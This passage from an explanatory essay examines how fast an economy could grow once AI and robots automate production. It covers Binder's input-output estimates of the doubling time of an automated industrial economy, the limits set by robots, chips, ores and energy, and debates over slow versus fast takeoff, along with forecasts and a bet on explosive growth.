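These calculations assume that every task is essential, which is probably too strict. A task that people insist on having a person do, such as playing professional football, limits output only if they would not accept more of something else instead. Care for a relative may be harder to replace with other goods and services. What AI cannot supply may also include inputs other than labour, such as land, which GATE lets users add as a fixed input.

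### Bottlenecks in coding and science

Writing code is one part of releasing software. If coding makes up a third of the cost and σ is 0.5, free and unlimited coding would raise the number of releases by only 50 percent, because people would still have to decide what to build, review the code and test it.

Later AI might do that work too, so a small gain from one generation of coding tools would not show that the next gain would also be small. Companies may also need time to reorganise around the tools they already have. More capable AI might do less to increase downloads, which depend on whether people want another program and have time to use it.

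In science, AI could suggest hypotheses faster than scientists can test them, which would move the bottleneck from finding hypotheses to testing them.

The backlog could grow even as science sped up, if scientists ran more tests than before but had new ideas even faster. Later AI could shorten the backlog by picking out the hypotheses most worth testing. But that would not make each test quicker, and fields differ greatly in how long a test takes. A computer can check a formal mathematical proof without waiting for anything in the outside world, while a field trial of a new wheat variety takes at least a growing season.

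## How fast could automated factories reproduce themselves?

If machines could do every job in mining, construction and manufacturing, the growth of those industries would be limited by how long existing factories, power plants and robots take to build a second set of themselves, rather than by the number of workers. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to calculate the Von Neumann growth rate, which is the fastest an economy can grow if it reinvests everything it makes.

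For an economy that makes only one good and never improves its technology, the earlier formula for growth under full automation becomes

*s* ÷ *v* − *d*,

where *v* is the capital needed to produce one unit of output a year, and *s* and *d* are still the share of output invested and the rate of depreciation. Suppose *v* is 1.1 and *d* is 10 percent. With full reinvestment, the economy grows at 1 ÷ 1.1 − 0.1 = 0.81 a year. This is a continuous rate, like the others in this section, so the doubling time is ln 2 ÷ 0.81 = 0.86 years, or about 10 months.

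| Share of output reinvested | Growth rate per year | Doubling time of output |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.81 | 10 months |
| 50% | 0.35 | 23 months |
| 30% | 0.17 | 4 years |
| 20% | 0.08 | 8.5 years |

Real factories also depend on their suppliers. A factory that needs half a machine's worth of equipment for every machine it makes per year could double in about four months, ignoring wear. But suppose each machine also takes 0.2 units of electricity to make, and a power plant needs two machines' worth of equipment for each unit it supplies per year. The factory needs another 0.4 machines' worth of power plant for each machine it makes per year. This raises the total capital needed from 0.5 to 0.9 machines' worth, and the doubling time from about four months to seven and a half.

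### A calculation for 400 industries

Damon Binder did this calculation for the whole US economy in *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), a series of articles based on input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other, such as the electricity and ore that go into a dollar's worth of aluminium. The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s. According to Binder's *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), Leontief used it in 1945 to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and was right to within a couple of percentage points.

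Binder combined the 2017 tables for about 400 industries with government data on the equipment and buildings each industry owns and how quickly they wear out. He assumed that robots and AI do all the work but that production methods never improve. For every good,

output = amount used up in making other goods + replacements for worn-out capital + *g* × amount already in use as capital.

The last term is new capital. At the maximum rate, every industry grows at the same rate *g*, and the calculation finds the mix of industries that gives the highest *g*. In that mix, machinery makes up 17 percent of output, compared with 1 percent in today's economy, and construction makes up 20 percent, compared with 5 percent. Robot manufacturing takes up only 1.4 percent and data centres 0.5 percent.

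The table converts Binder's growth rates into doubling times for physical output, adding one obstacle at a time. "Emergency hours" means that every plant runs around the clock, as in wartime, except during maintenance.

| Obstacles included | Current hours | Emergency hours | No stops at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (labour is free) | 14 months | 10 months | 6 months |
| Cost of robots and computing | 15 months | 11 months | 7 months |
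| Mining and fuel need twice the capital | 16 months | 12 months | 7 months |
| Construction and delivery delays | 18 months | 14 months | 9 months |
| Part of output goes to consumption | 36 months | 26 months | 15 months |

Binder expects an automated economy to operate between the last two columns, which gives a doubling time of 9 to 14 months before accounting for consumption. In coarser data for 18 rich countries, the United States is typical. Its doubling time under free labour and current hours was 1.3 years, and most of the others fell between 1.0 and 1.8 years. Britain and Ireland had shorter doubling times, but Binder considers their data unreliable.

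These are estimates of what full automation would make possible. Vasco Grilo reposted Moorhouse's interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), on a discussion forum and commented that the analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but reveal very little about how likely it is. Binder partly agrees, writing that forecasts of slow growth are implicitly forecasts that full automation won't happen, and that they may be right.

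### Robots and computing

Binder assumes a humanoid robot costs $30,000 to make, because its parts resemble a car's. If the robot worked nearly all 8,760 hours of the year in place of people paid $30 an hour, it would do about $260,000 worth of work a year and pay for itself in six weeks.

Computing looks even cheaper. A server with eight AI chips costs about $425,000, including its share of the data centre, and performs roughly 30 × 10^15 operations a second. If matching a brain takes 10^15 operations a second, as Carlsmith estimates, one server running around the clock can replace about 130 people who each work 2,000 hours a year. If each worker costs $70,000 a year, the server would pay for itself in less than three weeks.

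Binder also tried making robots and computing ten times as expensive. In his table, this cuts the growth rate at emergency hours from 0.79 to 0.46 and raises the doubling time from 11 to 18 months. This is a large effect, although his August article says it would not be significant. Carlsmith's plausible range for the brain's computing power spans four orders of magnitude. If AI workers needed 100 times as much computing as Binder assumes, a $425,000 server would replace just over one person. That would severely slow growth at first, although the cost of running AI of a given ability has been falling fast.

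### Ore and oil

Rapid growth would use up the best mineral deposits first. Copper is the most important case among the common metals. Copper ore contained about 2 percent copper in 1900 and contains about 0.5 percent today. Nearly all the copper ever mined is still in use, so doubling the world's capital means mining roughly as much again. That would lower the ore's copper content to about 0.37 percent and raise the capital needed per tonne of copper 1.4-fold. In an economy ten times as large, the ore would contain about 0.15 percent copper, and the capital needed per tonne would be 3.3 times today's.

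At concentrations below about 0.1 percent, copper atoms are locked inside ordinary rock, and extracting them might take 100 to 1,000 times as much energy. But aluminium could replace copper in most wiring before ores become that poor, and neither aluminium nor iron is likely to run short. Binder estimates that worsening ores would lower the growth rate by only about 0.02 over the first several doublings.

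Oil is a much harder limit. People have extracted about 1,570 billion barrels, and about 1,500 billion remain that can be recovered with current technology. Binder estimates that building a second economy's worth of capital would take 700 to 1,000 billion barrels, including the fuel burned in the process. Reaching five times today's capital would take at least 2,500 billion, more than the recoverable supply. Gas could last until the economy was eight to ten times its present size, and coal much longer, but burning that much would be disastrous for the climate.

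Binder therefore also modelled an economy that runs on electricity without fossil fuels. Before accounting for delays and consumption, the growth rate at emergency hours falls from 0.79 to 0.50 with nuclear power and 0.45 with solar panels and batteries, using costs projected for 2030. With 2023 costs, the solar figure is 0.37. Both solar figures are optimistic because they include only four hours of battery storage, which would not last a night.

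The main table understates this slowdown. Its third row is supposed to cover both worse ores and the switch to clean power, but its growth rate is 0.70, far above 0.45 or 0.50. A doubling time of about a year therefore depends on burning fossil fuels or on better clean technology than Binder assumes.

### Time to build

A factory under construction produces nothing. In a fast-growing economy this is expensive, because the same materials could have gone into something that was already making more machines. If capital takes an average of τ years to come into use, the growth rate *g* falls below the rate without delays, *g*₀, until

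*g* × e^(*g*τ) = *g*₀.

Binder's illustration uses average delays of six months for structures and about one month for equipment. Each makes up about half of the capital, so the overall average delay, τ, is about 0.3 years. The formula then lowers the growth rate from 0.79 to 0.65 per year, close to the 0.66 from Binder's full model. With delays of two years for structures and six months for equipment, both methods give about 0.45 per year, so the doubling time is about 18 months, compared with 11 months without delays.

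Builders finished Tesla's Shanghai car factory in 168 days, but most factories take one to two years. The average delay between material arriving and the factory being finished is only about half the construction time, because much of the material arrives late in the project. Binder thinks robot crews working around the clock could finish a factory in three to six months.

Delays reduce the growth rate less when it is already low. For the solar economy, a delay τ of 0.3 years lowers the growth rate from 0.45 to 0.40 per year, so the economy doubles every 21 months.

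### Who would buy the output?

In Binder's calculation, factories sell mostly to other factories. Steel mills supply machine makers, for example, and use the machines to make more steel, so consumer purchases don't have to keep pace with production. But someone still has to decide to keep reinvesting, and Americans now consume about four-fifths of what they produce. In the one-good economy, reinvesting 20 percent of output instead of 100 percent cuts the growth rate from 81 to 8 percent. Choices about consumption could therefore slow growth more than any of the physical obstacles in Binder's main table.

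Binder calculates that the economy would double every 20 months if people reinvested half of output. The earlier table gives 23 months because it subtracts depreciation after splitting output between consumption and reinvestment. Consumption would also double every 20 months, so within a few years people would consume more than if they had reinvested much less from the start.

To estimate how much people would choose to reinvest, Binder uses a standard model in which the best growth rate is

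(Von Neumann growth rate − discount rate) ÷ η.

The discount rate measures how much less people value the future than the present, and η measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as they get richer. Surveys and studies put η between about 1 and 2. With a discount rate of 10 percent and an η of 1.5, a Von Neumann growth rate of 0.59 falls to 0.33, which implies a doubling time close to the 26 months in the main table. The same values would give the solar economy a growth rate of 0.20 and a doubling time of three and a half years.

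Binder suspects that competition would push reinvestment higher. Suppose two countries start out equal and could each grow at a rate of 0.8 a year by reinvesting everything, but one of them reinvests only half. After two years, the country that reinvests everything produces 2.2 times as much as the other. A country that banned the robots would fall behind even faster, so Binder expects regulation to slow an industrial explosion but not stop it. The argument is strongest where countries fear each other's armies. It gives much less reason to expect high reinvestment in a world with effective treaties, or with one country so far ahead that it has no rivals.

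Consumer demand is unlikely to run out early. Binder estimates that giving everyone in the world the living standards of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output, or over three doublings.

### Getting there from today's economy

An economy that now makes mostly consumer goods and services cannot start doubling every year at once, because it has too few of the factories that make machines. Suppose investors put a fraction *i* of GDP each year into a fully automated sector that also reinvests all its own output. If that sector grows at a rate *g*, and it needs *k* years' worth of GDP in capital to match the existing economy, total output doubles after

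ln(1 + *g* × *k* ÷ *i*) ÷ *g* years.

This takes four and a half years if *g* is 0.59, *k* is 3 and *i* is 13 percent, roughly what the United States now invests in physical capital. If *i* is 0.1 percent, it takes about 13 years. Investing 130 times less makes it take less than three times as long because most of the growth comes from the sector's own output.

Binder's fuller model tracks 71 industries and keeps consumption from falling below today's level. Output of machinery and metals doubles within months, because the economy now makes little of them compared with what rapid growth needs. Electricity output grows slowest, because the industry is already large and power plants take a lot of capital. Binder expects it to double in about four years and again in another two.

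| Assumptions | First doubling of electricity | Second doubling |
|---|---|---|
| Current hours, no delays | 4.3 years | 1.9 years |
| Emergency hours, no delays | 2.4 years | 1.4 years |
| Emergency hours, half-year delay, half of GDP reinvested | 4.3 years | 2.3 years |

Reinvesting more than about 70 percent of GDP hardly helps in these early years, because the industries that make machines cannot expand any faster. Tearing down existing buildings for materials saves a few months at most, because most are homes and shops that people still use and that would contribute little to building a steel mill.

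The model starts with AI and robots that can already do every job, so it leaves out any time needed to develop reliable robots, build the first robot factories or persuade investors.

### How many robots can factories make now?

Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, collected figures on actual robot production for Epoch AI.

| Robot type | Made in 2025 | Recent doubling time of yearly production |
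|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | 8 years |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 3.5 years |

The six-month doubling time for humanoids is a poor guide to the future. Production started from almost nothing, and most buyers want the robots for research or marketing because they can't yet do much useful work.

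Wars provide some evidence of how fast factories can expand when money is hardly a limit. US production of fighter planes grew 2.8-fold a year during the Second World War, and tank production grew 4.5-fold a year, doubling in under six months. Whole industries can therefore grow faster than Binder's economy does. But those factories drew steel, machine tools and workers from the rest of the country, which an entire economy cannot do.

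Denain and Rivière consider what would happen if demand for capable robots surged at the end of 2027. New factories would take six to nine months to build in China and two years or more in most Western countries. The component in shortest supply would be reducers, the precision gears that let a small motor move a heavy limb. If every suitable reducer made today went into humanoids, there would be enough for about 500,000 robots a year. But reducers don't need the extreme precision of computer chips, and Chinese suppliers are already expanding.

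Denain and Rivière conclude that the world could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million. Binder expects tens of millions within a few years of full automation. Much of the gap may arise because Denain and Rivière leave out robots that build robots and assume that ordinary engineers and managers run the expansion.

Even at the lower figures, robots could do a great deal of work. Binder assumes that a robot running around the clock replaces about four workers, so 10 million robots could do the work of 40 million people. That assumes the software is good enough to do the work, which production figures don't measure.

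### Could chip production keep up?

Chip factories are among the hardest to build. *Why AGI May Not Significantly Accelerate Chip Manufacturing*, an article by an engineer at a Samsung chip factory, estimates that AI able to do all office work at ten times human speed would raise annual growth in advanced chip capacity from 14 percent to only 17 or 18 percent over the next two to three years. The engineer argues that adding humanoid robots would barely change this, because machines already do nearly everything in these factories except repairs.

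A new chip plant takes two to four years to build, and only one company, ASML, makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Once a plant opens, engineers spend another year or two learning how to make chips with few defects. A batch can take months to pass through thousands of steps, and a small change at one step may cause a fault hundreds of steps later. AI could analyse the faults much faster but would still have to wait for the next batch.

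These are good reasons to expect chips to lag in the first few years. But the 20 to 30 percent speed-up is a guess, as the engineer says, and it covers too short a period to show what a much larger industrial base could do. If chip plants take three years to build, an economy can start more of them three years before it needs them. This is costly at high growth rates, but Binder's fast-growing economy spends so little of its output on computing that it could afford even a severalfold increase in cost.

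Whether chips hold back the first doublings depends mostly on how much computing an AI worker needs. If one server could run 130 AI workers, replacing about 160 million American workers would take around 10 million AI chips. If AI workers needed 100 times as much computing, it would take a billion chips, and growth in chip production of 18 percent a year would severely limit those doublings.

### Would an automated economy use the methods of 2017?

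Binder's main estimate keeps the production methods of 2017, which companies chose when labour was expensive and borrowing was cheap. In an automated economy, robots and computing would cost about 8 percent as much as today's workers, but tying up capital would be very expensive because that capital could otherwise double in about a year. Binder therefore expects the true growth rate to be considerably higher than this estimate.

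Factories without people don't need offices, lunchrooms, driver's cabs or payroll departments. Removing these raises the growth rate from 0.68 to 0.88, with construction delays included. (The 0.68 leaves out the extra cost of mining and fuel.) Machines could also be cheaper and wear out sooner. There is little point in building a machine to last 30 years if the economy doubles every year, because output would grow a billionfold in that time. Adding shorter-lived equipment, better management and more labour-intensive methods raises the rate to about 1.3, for a doubling time of six and a half months.

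The Von Neumann growth rate of the US economy has more than halved since 1947, because companies replaced workers with machines and so needed more capital for each unit of output. Once robots made labour cheap, older methods could also speed up growth. For example, a steel mill with fifty workers and little machinery could be the better choice. Binder found 97 industries with products similar enough to compare across the decades, and had the model use the cheapest method from 1947, 1963, 1972, 1987 or 2017 for each. Together with most of the other savings, this raised the growth rate to between 1.7 and 1.8, or a doubling time of about five months.

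Binder's central range for the doubling time with existing or historical methods is four to eight months. The time saved by removing offices is the most secure part of this estimate. The gains from labour-intensive methods are less certain, because they rest on studies of how companies respond to small changes in wages, whereas robots would cut the cost of labour by more than 90 percent. Binder also did not recalculate the effects of depletion for the new methods. Fossil fuels would run down sooner in an economy that doubled every five months, and a solar grid like today's could not grow nearly that fast.

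### How quickly could an energy system pay for itself?

How fast an energy system can reproduce is limited by how long it takes to repay the energy used to build it. In an example from the fourth part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, a solar panel takes 100 megajoules to make and produces 10 megajoules a day, so its energy payback time is ten days. The growth rate can be at most 1 divided by the payback time, or 10% a day in this example, so the panels could double no faster than about once a week.

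Binder estimates an energy payback time of about 1.6 years for an electricity industry built from today's solar panels. This limits growth to 0.64 a year, or a doubling time of 13 months, even if energy were the only constraint. Most of the material in a panel is there to make it last for decades outdoors, and a fast-growing economy wouldn't need panels to last that long.

Binder therefore designed a panel to last one year. It is a thin plastic film, weighing about 100 grams per square metre, that robots would roll out over the ground. The whole system, including batteries and a 1,000-kilometre power line, takes about 10 days to generate the energy used to make it. The factories that make it also take energy to build, and counting that energy raises the shortest doubling time to 13 days. Manufacturing delays raise it to 16 days.

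This is a limit for energy alone, and a whole economy could grow much more slowly. If energy were free but other technology stayed the same, Binder's growth rate would rise only from 1.15 to about 1.5, because machine tools and steel would then limit it. Robots and chips have longer supply chains than solar film, and nobody has worked out a similar limit for them. The design depends on light-absorbing materials that no company makes at scale, and on a battery catalyst that researchers have tested for hundreds of hours, not a year. The design would use up known reserves of caesium and iodine after a few doublings of world energy use, though seawater could supply more iodine and other designs might avoid caesium.

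### From directed workers to molecular machines

In *The Industrial Explosion*, Davidson and Hadshar (2025) divide the process into three stages. In the first, AI directs human workers, which they argue could raise physical output tenfold within a few years. In the second, robots replace the workers, and robot factories build more robot factories. They estimate that this stage would have a doubling time of about a year with current technology, which agrees with Binder's estimate. The last stage is atomically precise manufacturing, in which tiny machines assemble products atom by atom and could copy themselves in days or weeks.

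The tenfold gain from directing people is hard to reconcile with factory data. Binder reports that in a typical US manufacturing industry, a plant at the 90th percentile of productivity gets about 50 percent more output from the same inputs than the average plant. If AI brought every plant up to that level, output would rise about 1.5-fold. The rest of a tenfold rise would have to come from more machinery, new technology or millions of office workers moving into physical jobs. All of these are possible, but it would take time to move and train people and to build the machines they would use.

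The last stage is far more speculative. Some algae and bacteria copy themselves in hours, so physics allows very fast reproduction. But algae can't generate electricity, move power over long distances or build anything large and rigid. Binder finds that molecular machines would face many of the same constraints as other technology if they had to store energy overnight or send it across a country, and their energy supply would take weeks to double. If they could do everything locally, a doubling time of several days would not break any energy limit. Nobody has built such machines, and Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?* (2026) places them last in the sequence. The estimate of days is therefore a much weaker guide to the coming decades than the estimate of a year, which is based on existing factories.

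### What if people still had to do some of the work?

Binder's growth rates assume that machines do every task in production. He argues that if people still had to do one task in twenty, everyone freed from the other nineteen could move to that one. Production could then grow 20-fold, or a little over four doublings, before it ran short of workers. If people still had to do one task in four, it could grow only fourfold, or two doublings.

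This reply works for jobs that most people can learn quickly, such as fitting pipes in awkward spaces with AI giving instructions. It works less well for rare skills. If chip factories still needed experienced engineers to find the causes of defects, large numbers of former accountants could not immediately replace them. The result also depends on people's share of the work at each stage of the supply chain, because a shortage in one essential industry can hold back all the others. Binder expects AI to take over the remaining tasks before production has grown 20-fold. That is plausible, but it is a forecast about AI, not a result of the input-output tables.

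Work outside the supply chain doesn't matter for this calculation. A country might keep human teachers and judges forever, and Baumol's cost disease would make nannies and singers very expensive, but factories could still build more factories.

### Would GDP double too?

Binder does not convert physical output into GDP, because an industrial explosion would drastically change the prices that any conversion depends on. In Epoch AI's *Economics of AI*, an October 2025 interview, the economist Phil Trammell makes the more general point that "real GDP is not a quantity". It is an index that weights the growth of each good by its share of spending.

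The same number of new factories could raise GDP a lot or a little, depending on the share of spending that goes to what they make. Suppose the output of machines and materials grows by 100 percent a year while everything else grows by 2 percent. If machines and materials make up 60 percent of spending, GDP grows by about 61 percent. If falling prices have reduced their share to 10 percent, GDP grows by about 12 percent, and at 2 percent of spending it grows by about 4 percent.

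The factories' output would keep a high share of spending for as long as owners put most of their income into new factories, because GDP counts investment as well as consumption. That share could fall quickly once people had enough manufactured goods and spent their money on land, personal care or other things that factories cannot supply. GDP growth might then drop back to a few percent, even though the factories could still double every year.

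## Would output speed up suddenly or gradually?

The world economy could grow unusually fast for years before it first doubles in a single year, or growth could look almost normal until shortly before then. Takeoff is the change from ordinary growth to the growth that powerful AI makes possible. In 2018, Paul Christiano proposed calling it slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles in one year, and fast if the one-year doubling comes first.

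A slow takeoff in this sense would still be extraordinary. Output that doubles in four years grows 19 percent a year, about five times the average since 2000. Christiano expects a slow takeoff because AI systems too weak to double output in a year might still raise it by 50 percent, and he thinks they would probably arrive years before systems that could double it.

History mostly fits that expectation. AI Impacts, a research group, looked for times when world output doubled in some number of years without first having doubled over a period four times as long. It found them only before 3000 BC, and output estimates for that period are little better than guesses. Even the Industrial Revolution was gradual by this standard.

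### Two routes to a one-year doubling

Output could jump even if AI improves gradually. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* points out that this happens if AI has little effect on the economy until it is almost good enough to transform it. A reply to it works through a simple case in which AI can fully replace people, so total output is what people produce plus what AI produces. If AI output triples every year, the first year in which the economy doubles is the one in which AI goes from matching human output to producing three times as much. Output also roughly doubles over the four years before that, so the takeoff only just counts as slow.

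The table extends this to other growth rates for AI output, assuming human output grows 3 percent a year. If AI output multiplies by *n* each year, the one-year doubling begins when AI output reaches 0.97 ÷ (*n* − 2) times human output.

| Yearly growth in AI output | AI's share of output when the one-year doubling begins | Growth of the economy in the year before | Growth over the four years before | Takeoff |
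|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 66% | 68% | 3.1-fold | Slow |
| 3-fold | 49% | 52% | 2.2-fold | Slow |
| 4-fold | 33% | 36% | 1.7-fold | Fast |
| 10-fold | 11% | 14% | 1.3-fold | Fast |

The dividing line is growth of about 3.2-fold a year, very close to the recent 3.3-fold annual growth in the world's stock of AI computing power. AI output would grow faster than the stock of chips if software kept improving, and more slowly if each extra AI worker added less than the last.

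The tenfold row shows what could happen if software improved first and output followed years later. The whole economy would grow by about 3 percent, then 4 percent, then 14 percent, and output would double the year after that. The 14 percent year would be the only clear warning in GDP, even though AI output had been growing tenfold every year.

Output would speed up much more gradually if investment and adoption grew steadily. Suppose growth starts at 3 percent and the growth rate rises by half each year, to 4.5 percent, 6.8 percent and so on. Output would complete its first four-year doubling in year 7 and its first one-year doubling in year 10. Physical industry seems more likely to speed up this way, as electricity output does in Binder's transition path.

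### What would make the change sudden?

Davidson's *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff* (2023) measured takeoff by what AI can do, not by output. Takeoff runs from the point when AI could readily do 20 percent of the cognitive tasks in the world economy to the point when it could do all of them. Davidson gave these probabilities, assuming AI reaches the second point by 2100.

| Time from 20% to 100% | All cognitive tasks | AI research only |
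|---|---|---|
| Under 3 months | 10% | not given |
| Under 1 year | 25% | 10% |
| Under 3 years | 50% | 30% |
| Under 10 years | 80% | 70% |

The economy-wide takeoff is faster because Davidson expected AI to automate its own research first. By the time AI could do a fifth of all cognitive work, it would already be doing more than a fifth of AI research, so it would be improving quickly.

The length of the takeoff depends on how much more effective compute (computing power adjusted for better software) AI needs to do every cognitive task than to do a fifth of them, and on how fast effective compute grows. Suppose AI needs 10,000 times as much. The takeoff would last four years if effective compute grew tenfold a year, and two years if it grew 100-fold a year.

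Events since 2023 fit the order Davidson expected. AI now does a substantial share of the work in AI research, and spending on computing has risen steeply, while growth in the wider economy has hardly changed. But nobody has measured the share of the world's cognitive tasks that AI could readily do, so we can't tell whether the takeoff period he forecast has begun. The probabilities are also about what AI can do, and economic output could lag behind that by years.

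The rise in output before full automation matters just as much. In GATE, growth can pass 20 percent long before full automation, which favours a gradual takeoff. In *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Sytsma (2025) found something closer to a threshold. The report simulates an advanced economy from 2025 to 2045 in 1,000 runs with different assumptions. It has two scenarios: "Tool World", where AI can only assist people, and "Agent World", where AI can replace them in both production and research, and the number of AI workers can multiply.

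| Scenario | Mean growth per year | Median growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1.8% | 1.8% |
| Tool World | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| Agent World | 5.8% | 4.6% |

On average, Agent World's output in 2045 is 3.6 times Tool World's, but a few extreme runs account for much of that. At the median growth rates, Agent World's output would be only about 1.7 times as large. In 2 percent of runs, Agent World grows more slowly than Tool World, because it has too little compute and its AI workers are barely better than people.

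In runs where AI makes up less than a quarter of the research workforce, Agent World grows only slightly faster than Tool World. Where AI makes up 90 percent or more, Agent World's growth rate is over 25 percentage points a year higher by 2045. Sytsma concludes that partial adoption may capture only a fraction of the gains. However, measuring AI as a share of the workforce makes the threshold look sharper than it is. A share of 50 percent means one AI researcher per human researcher, 90 percent means nine, and 99.9 percent means 999. The top group therefore includes economies with far more researchers than the others, and growth might rise quite smoothly with the number of researchers.

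Agent World's results depend mostly on how many AI workers a given amount of computing can run. Sytsma varied that number a thousandfold because there is no direct evidence on it. The model also assumes that AI workers can replace people in every task, so no bottleneck tasks slow growth.

Slow adoption makes a gradual takeoff more likely. *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) summarises a Goldman Sachs forecast based on a pattern in which productivity booms begin about 20 years after a breakthrough, when half of businesses have adopted it. Shortages of chips and electricity would also spread growth over a longer period. Sytsma cites an estimate that AI data centres could need 327 gigawatts of power worldwide by 2030, nearly four times the 2022 level.

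Early investment in data centres and robot factories could make growth more gradual or more sudden. It raises output gradually as companies build, but it also leaves a large stock of hardware that better software could put to use almost at once. Regulation could also have either effect. Rules that slow AI development would probably make growth more gradual, whereas rules that only restrict AI's use could let capabilities build up and then cause a jump in output when governments lift the restrictions.

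### Forecasts from almost nothing to yearly doublings

The estimates Cunningham collected vary widely. Acemoglu expects AI to add 0.07 percentage points to annual productivity growth over ten years. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) expects 0.4 to 1.3 points in the countries most exposed to AI, and Goldman Sachs expects about 1.5. At the high end, total growth reaches about 18 percent a year in a model by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, and 30 percent in GATE.

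Much of this gap comes from forecasting different things. Acemoglu starts with the 20 percent of US tasks that studies considered exposed to AI, and assumes that companies can profitably automate 23 percent of those within ten years, which is 4.6 percent of all tasks. AI cuts labour costs in those tasks by 27 percent, and labour is a little over half of total cost, so

0.046 × 0.27 × 0.57 ≈ 0.7 percent over ten years.

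Automating every exposed task would raise this to only about 3 percent. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* compares Acemoglu's forecast with one by Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel, who used the same formula with different inputs. Their median was 0.68 points a year, nearly ten times Acemoglu's forecast. Neither forecast includes AI workers that multiply or AI that speeds up research, so neither could produce explosive growth with any plausible inputs. Korinek and Suh's model and GATE instead simulate what happens if AI comes to do nearly everything.

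A model's result may also differ from its author's forecast. Ege Erdil, GATE's lead author, does not expect US growth to average 30 percent over the next ten years. In *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast*, his median date for US growth to exceed 5 percent is between 2055 and 2060.

Some people who build AI expect double-digit growth much sooner. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, list several of their forecasts. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, says AI could push growth to about 10 to 15 percent a year. Leopold Aschenbrenner, in his essay *Situational Awareness*, raises the possibility of 30 percent or more in the decade ahead. Sholto Douglas, an Anthropic researcher, advises people to plan for "economic doublings" in the 2030s.

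The economists Moll and Imas accept that explosive growth is possible in theory, and that even an undergraduate growth model can produce it once machines replace labour. Tamay Besiroglu points out in *The Great Inflection?*, a 2023 debate in Asterisk, that poorer countries have often grown at double-digit rates while catching up. Catching up is easier than growing at the technological frontier, because the technology already exists, but these countries show that an economy can build factories, train people and reorganise itself at that speed.

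### The case against double-digit growth soon

Moll and Imas are very optimistic about AI and expect its capabilities to keep growing very rapidly, but they consider economic growth above 10 percent extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. They suggest 4 to 5 percent as a more reasonable baseline, though they don't call it a forecast because the uncertainty is enormous. They add that even Anthropic's own economic model reaches double-digit growth only in its "extreme" scenario.

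They recommend first asking how much richer we will be in 15 years, then working out the growth rate. Growth of only 4.7 percent a year would make us twice as rich by then, even though that sounds like a great deal.

| Growth per year | Output after 15 years (start = 1) | After 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.3 | 1.8 |
| 4.7% | 2 | 4 |
| 10% | 4.2 | 17 |
| 15% | 8.1 | 66 |
| 30% | 51 | 2,600 |
| 100% | 33,000 | 1.1 billion |

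The more slowly output grows at first, the faster it must grow later to double by a given date. If it grows 2 percent a year for the first five years, it must then grow 6.1 percent a year to double by year 15.

This is a good way to catch a poorly thought-out forecast. It is weaker evidence about what will happen, because people's sense of a plausible level comes from living in an economy that grows 2 percent a year. In the 1970s, few people would have readily imagined chips with 50 million times as many transistors.

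Moll and Imas argue that double-digit growth requires five things, all of which must hold:

1. AI automates work quickly and throughout the economy.
2. People keep spending heavily on what AI automates, instead of moving their spending to messy jobs, personal relationships or scarce physical inputs.
3. Somebody buys the output, and companies invest to produce it.
4. AI-driven cyberattacks do not destroy much economic value.
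5. AI automates research and so makes technology improve explosively.

The first two are the most serious obstacles. Growth depends heavily on how fast automation spreads, and cost disease moves spending towards whatever remains.

The other three are less demanding than they look. The third reflects an old worry. *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?* quotes the writer Martin Ford, who argues that an economy based on mass production must decline once machines take most jobs, because workers are also the customers. But demand would fall short only if owners neither consumed nor reinvested enough of what they earned. Cyberattacks would have to destroy value about as fast as AI created it.

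The fifth condition isn't strictly necessary, since economies can grow explosively without better technology in the models of Binder and of Erdil and Besiroglu. But faster research would make double-digit growth easier to reach, especially while AI workers were still expensive.

A list of conditions can also make an outcome seem less likely than it is, because meeting one condition can make others more likely. If the five conditions were independent and each had a 70 percent chance, the chance of all five holding would be 17 percent. But AI good enough to automate the whole economy quickly would probably also be good at research, so the combined chance would be higher.

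### A bet on 15 percent

Moll has bet money on this view. Under *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), the fast-growth side wins if US real GDP per person in any quarter up to the end of 2033 is at least 15 percent above its previous peak. The peak is the highest quarterly figure recorded up to a year earlier, so a rebound from a recession doesn't count. The population figure includes only humans, even if official statistics later include AI systems.

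The philosopher William MacAskill staked $10,000 against $40,000 from Moll. Two other people staked $25,000 each against $100,000 each from Andrew Ho. The odds are 4 to 1, so those betting on fast growth break even if their chance of winning is 20 percent. They should probably want a higher chance, because the winnings would arrive when people were much richer and extra money mattered less. This applies less to MacAskill, whose winnings would go to charity.

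The bet may not settle whether growth will take off, or how quickly. If the US economy grew 12 percent a year from 2028 to 2033, Moll would win, although his argument with Imas would have failed. He could also win and then see growth take off in 2034. A single year at 15 percent would not show whether takeoff was slow or fast, since output growing at that rate takes five years to double.

### Why the two groups do not converge

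The two sides moved slightly further apart when they tried to persuade each other in a 2022 forecasting tournament. Asterisk's *Why can’t technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) describes how 89 superforecasters (people with unusually accurate forecasting records) and 80 AI experts estimated the chance that the world economy would grow more than 15 percent in some year before 2100. The median superforecaster said 5 percent and the median AI expert 25 percent. They then read each other's reasoning and were rewarded for predicting what the other group would say. The superforecasters' median fell to 2.5 percent, while the experts' stayed at 25 percent.

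In a follow-up, 22 people with opposing views each spent 20 to 80 hours over two months learning to summarise the other side's arguments to its satisfaction. Their forecasts still did not converge.

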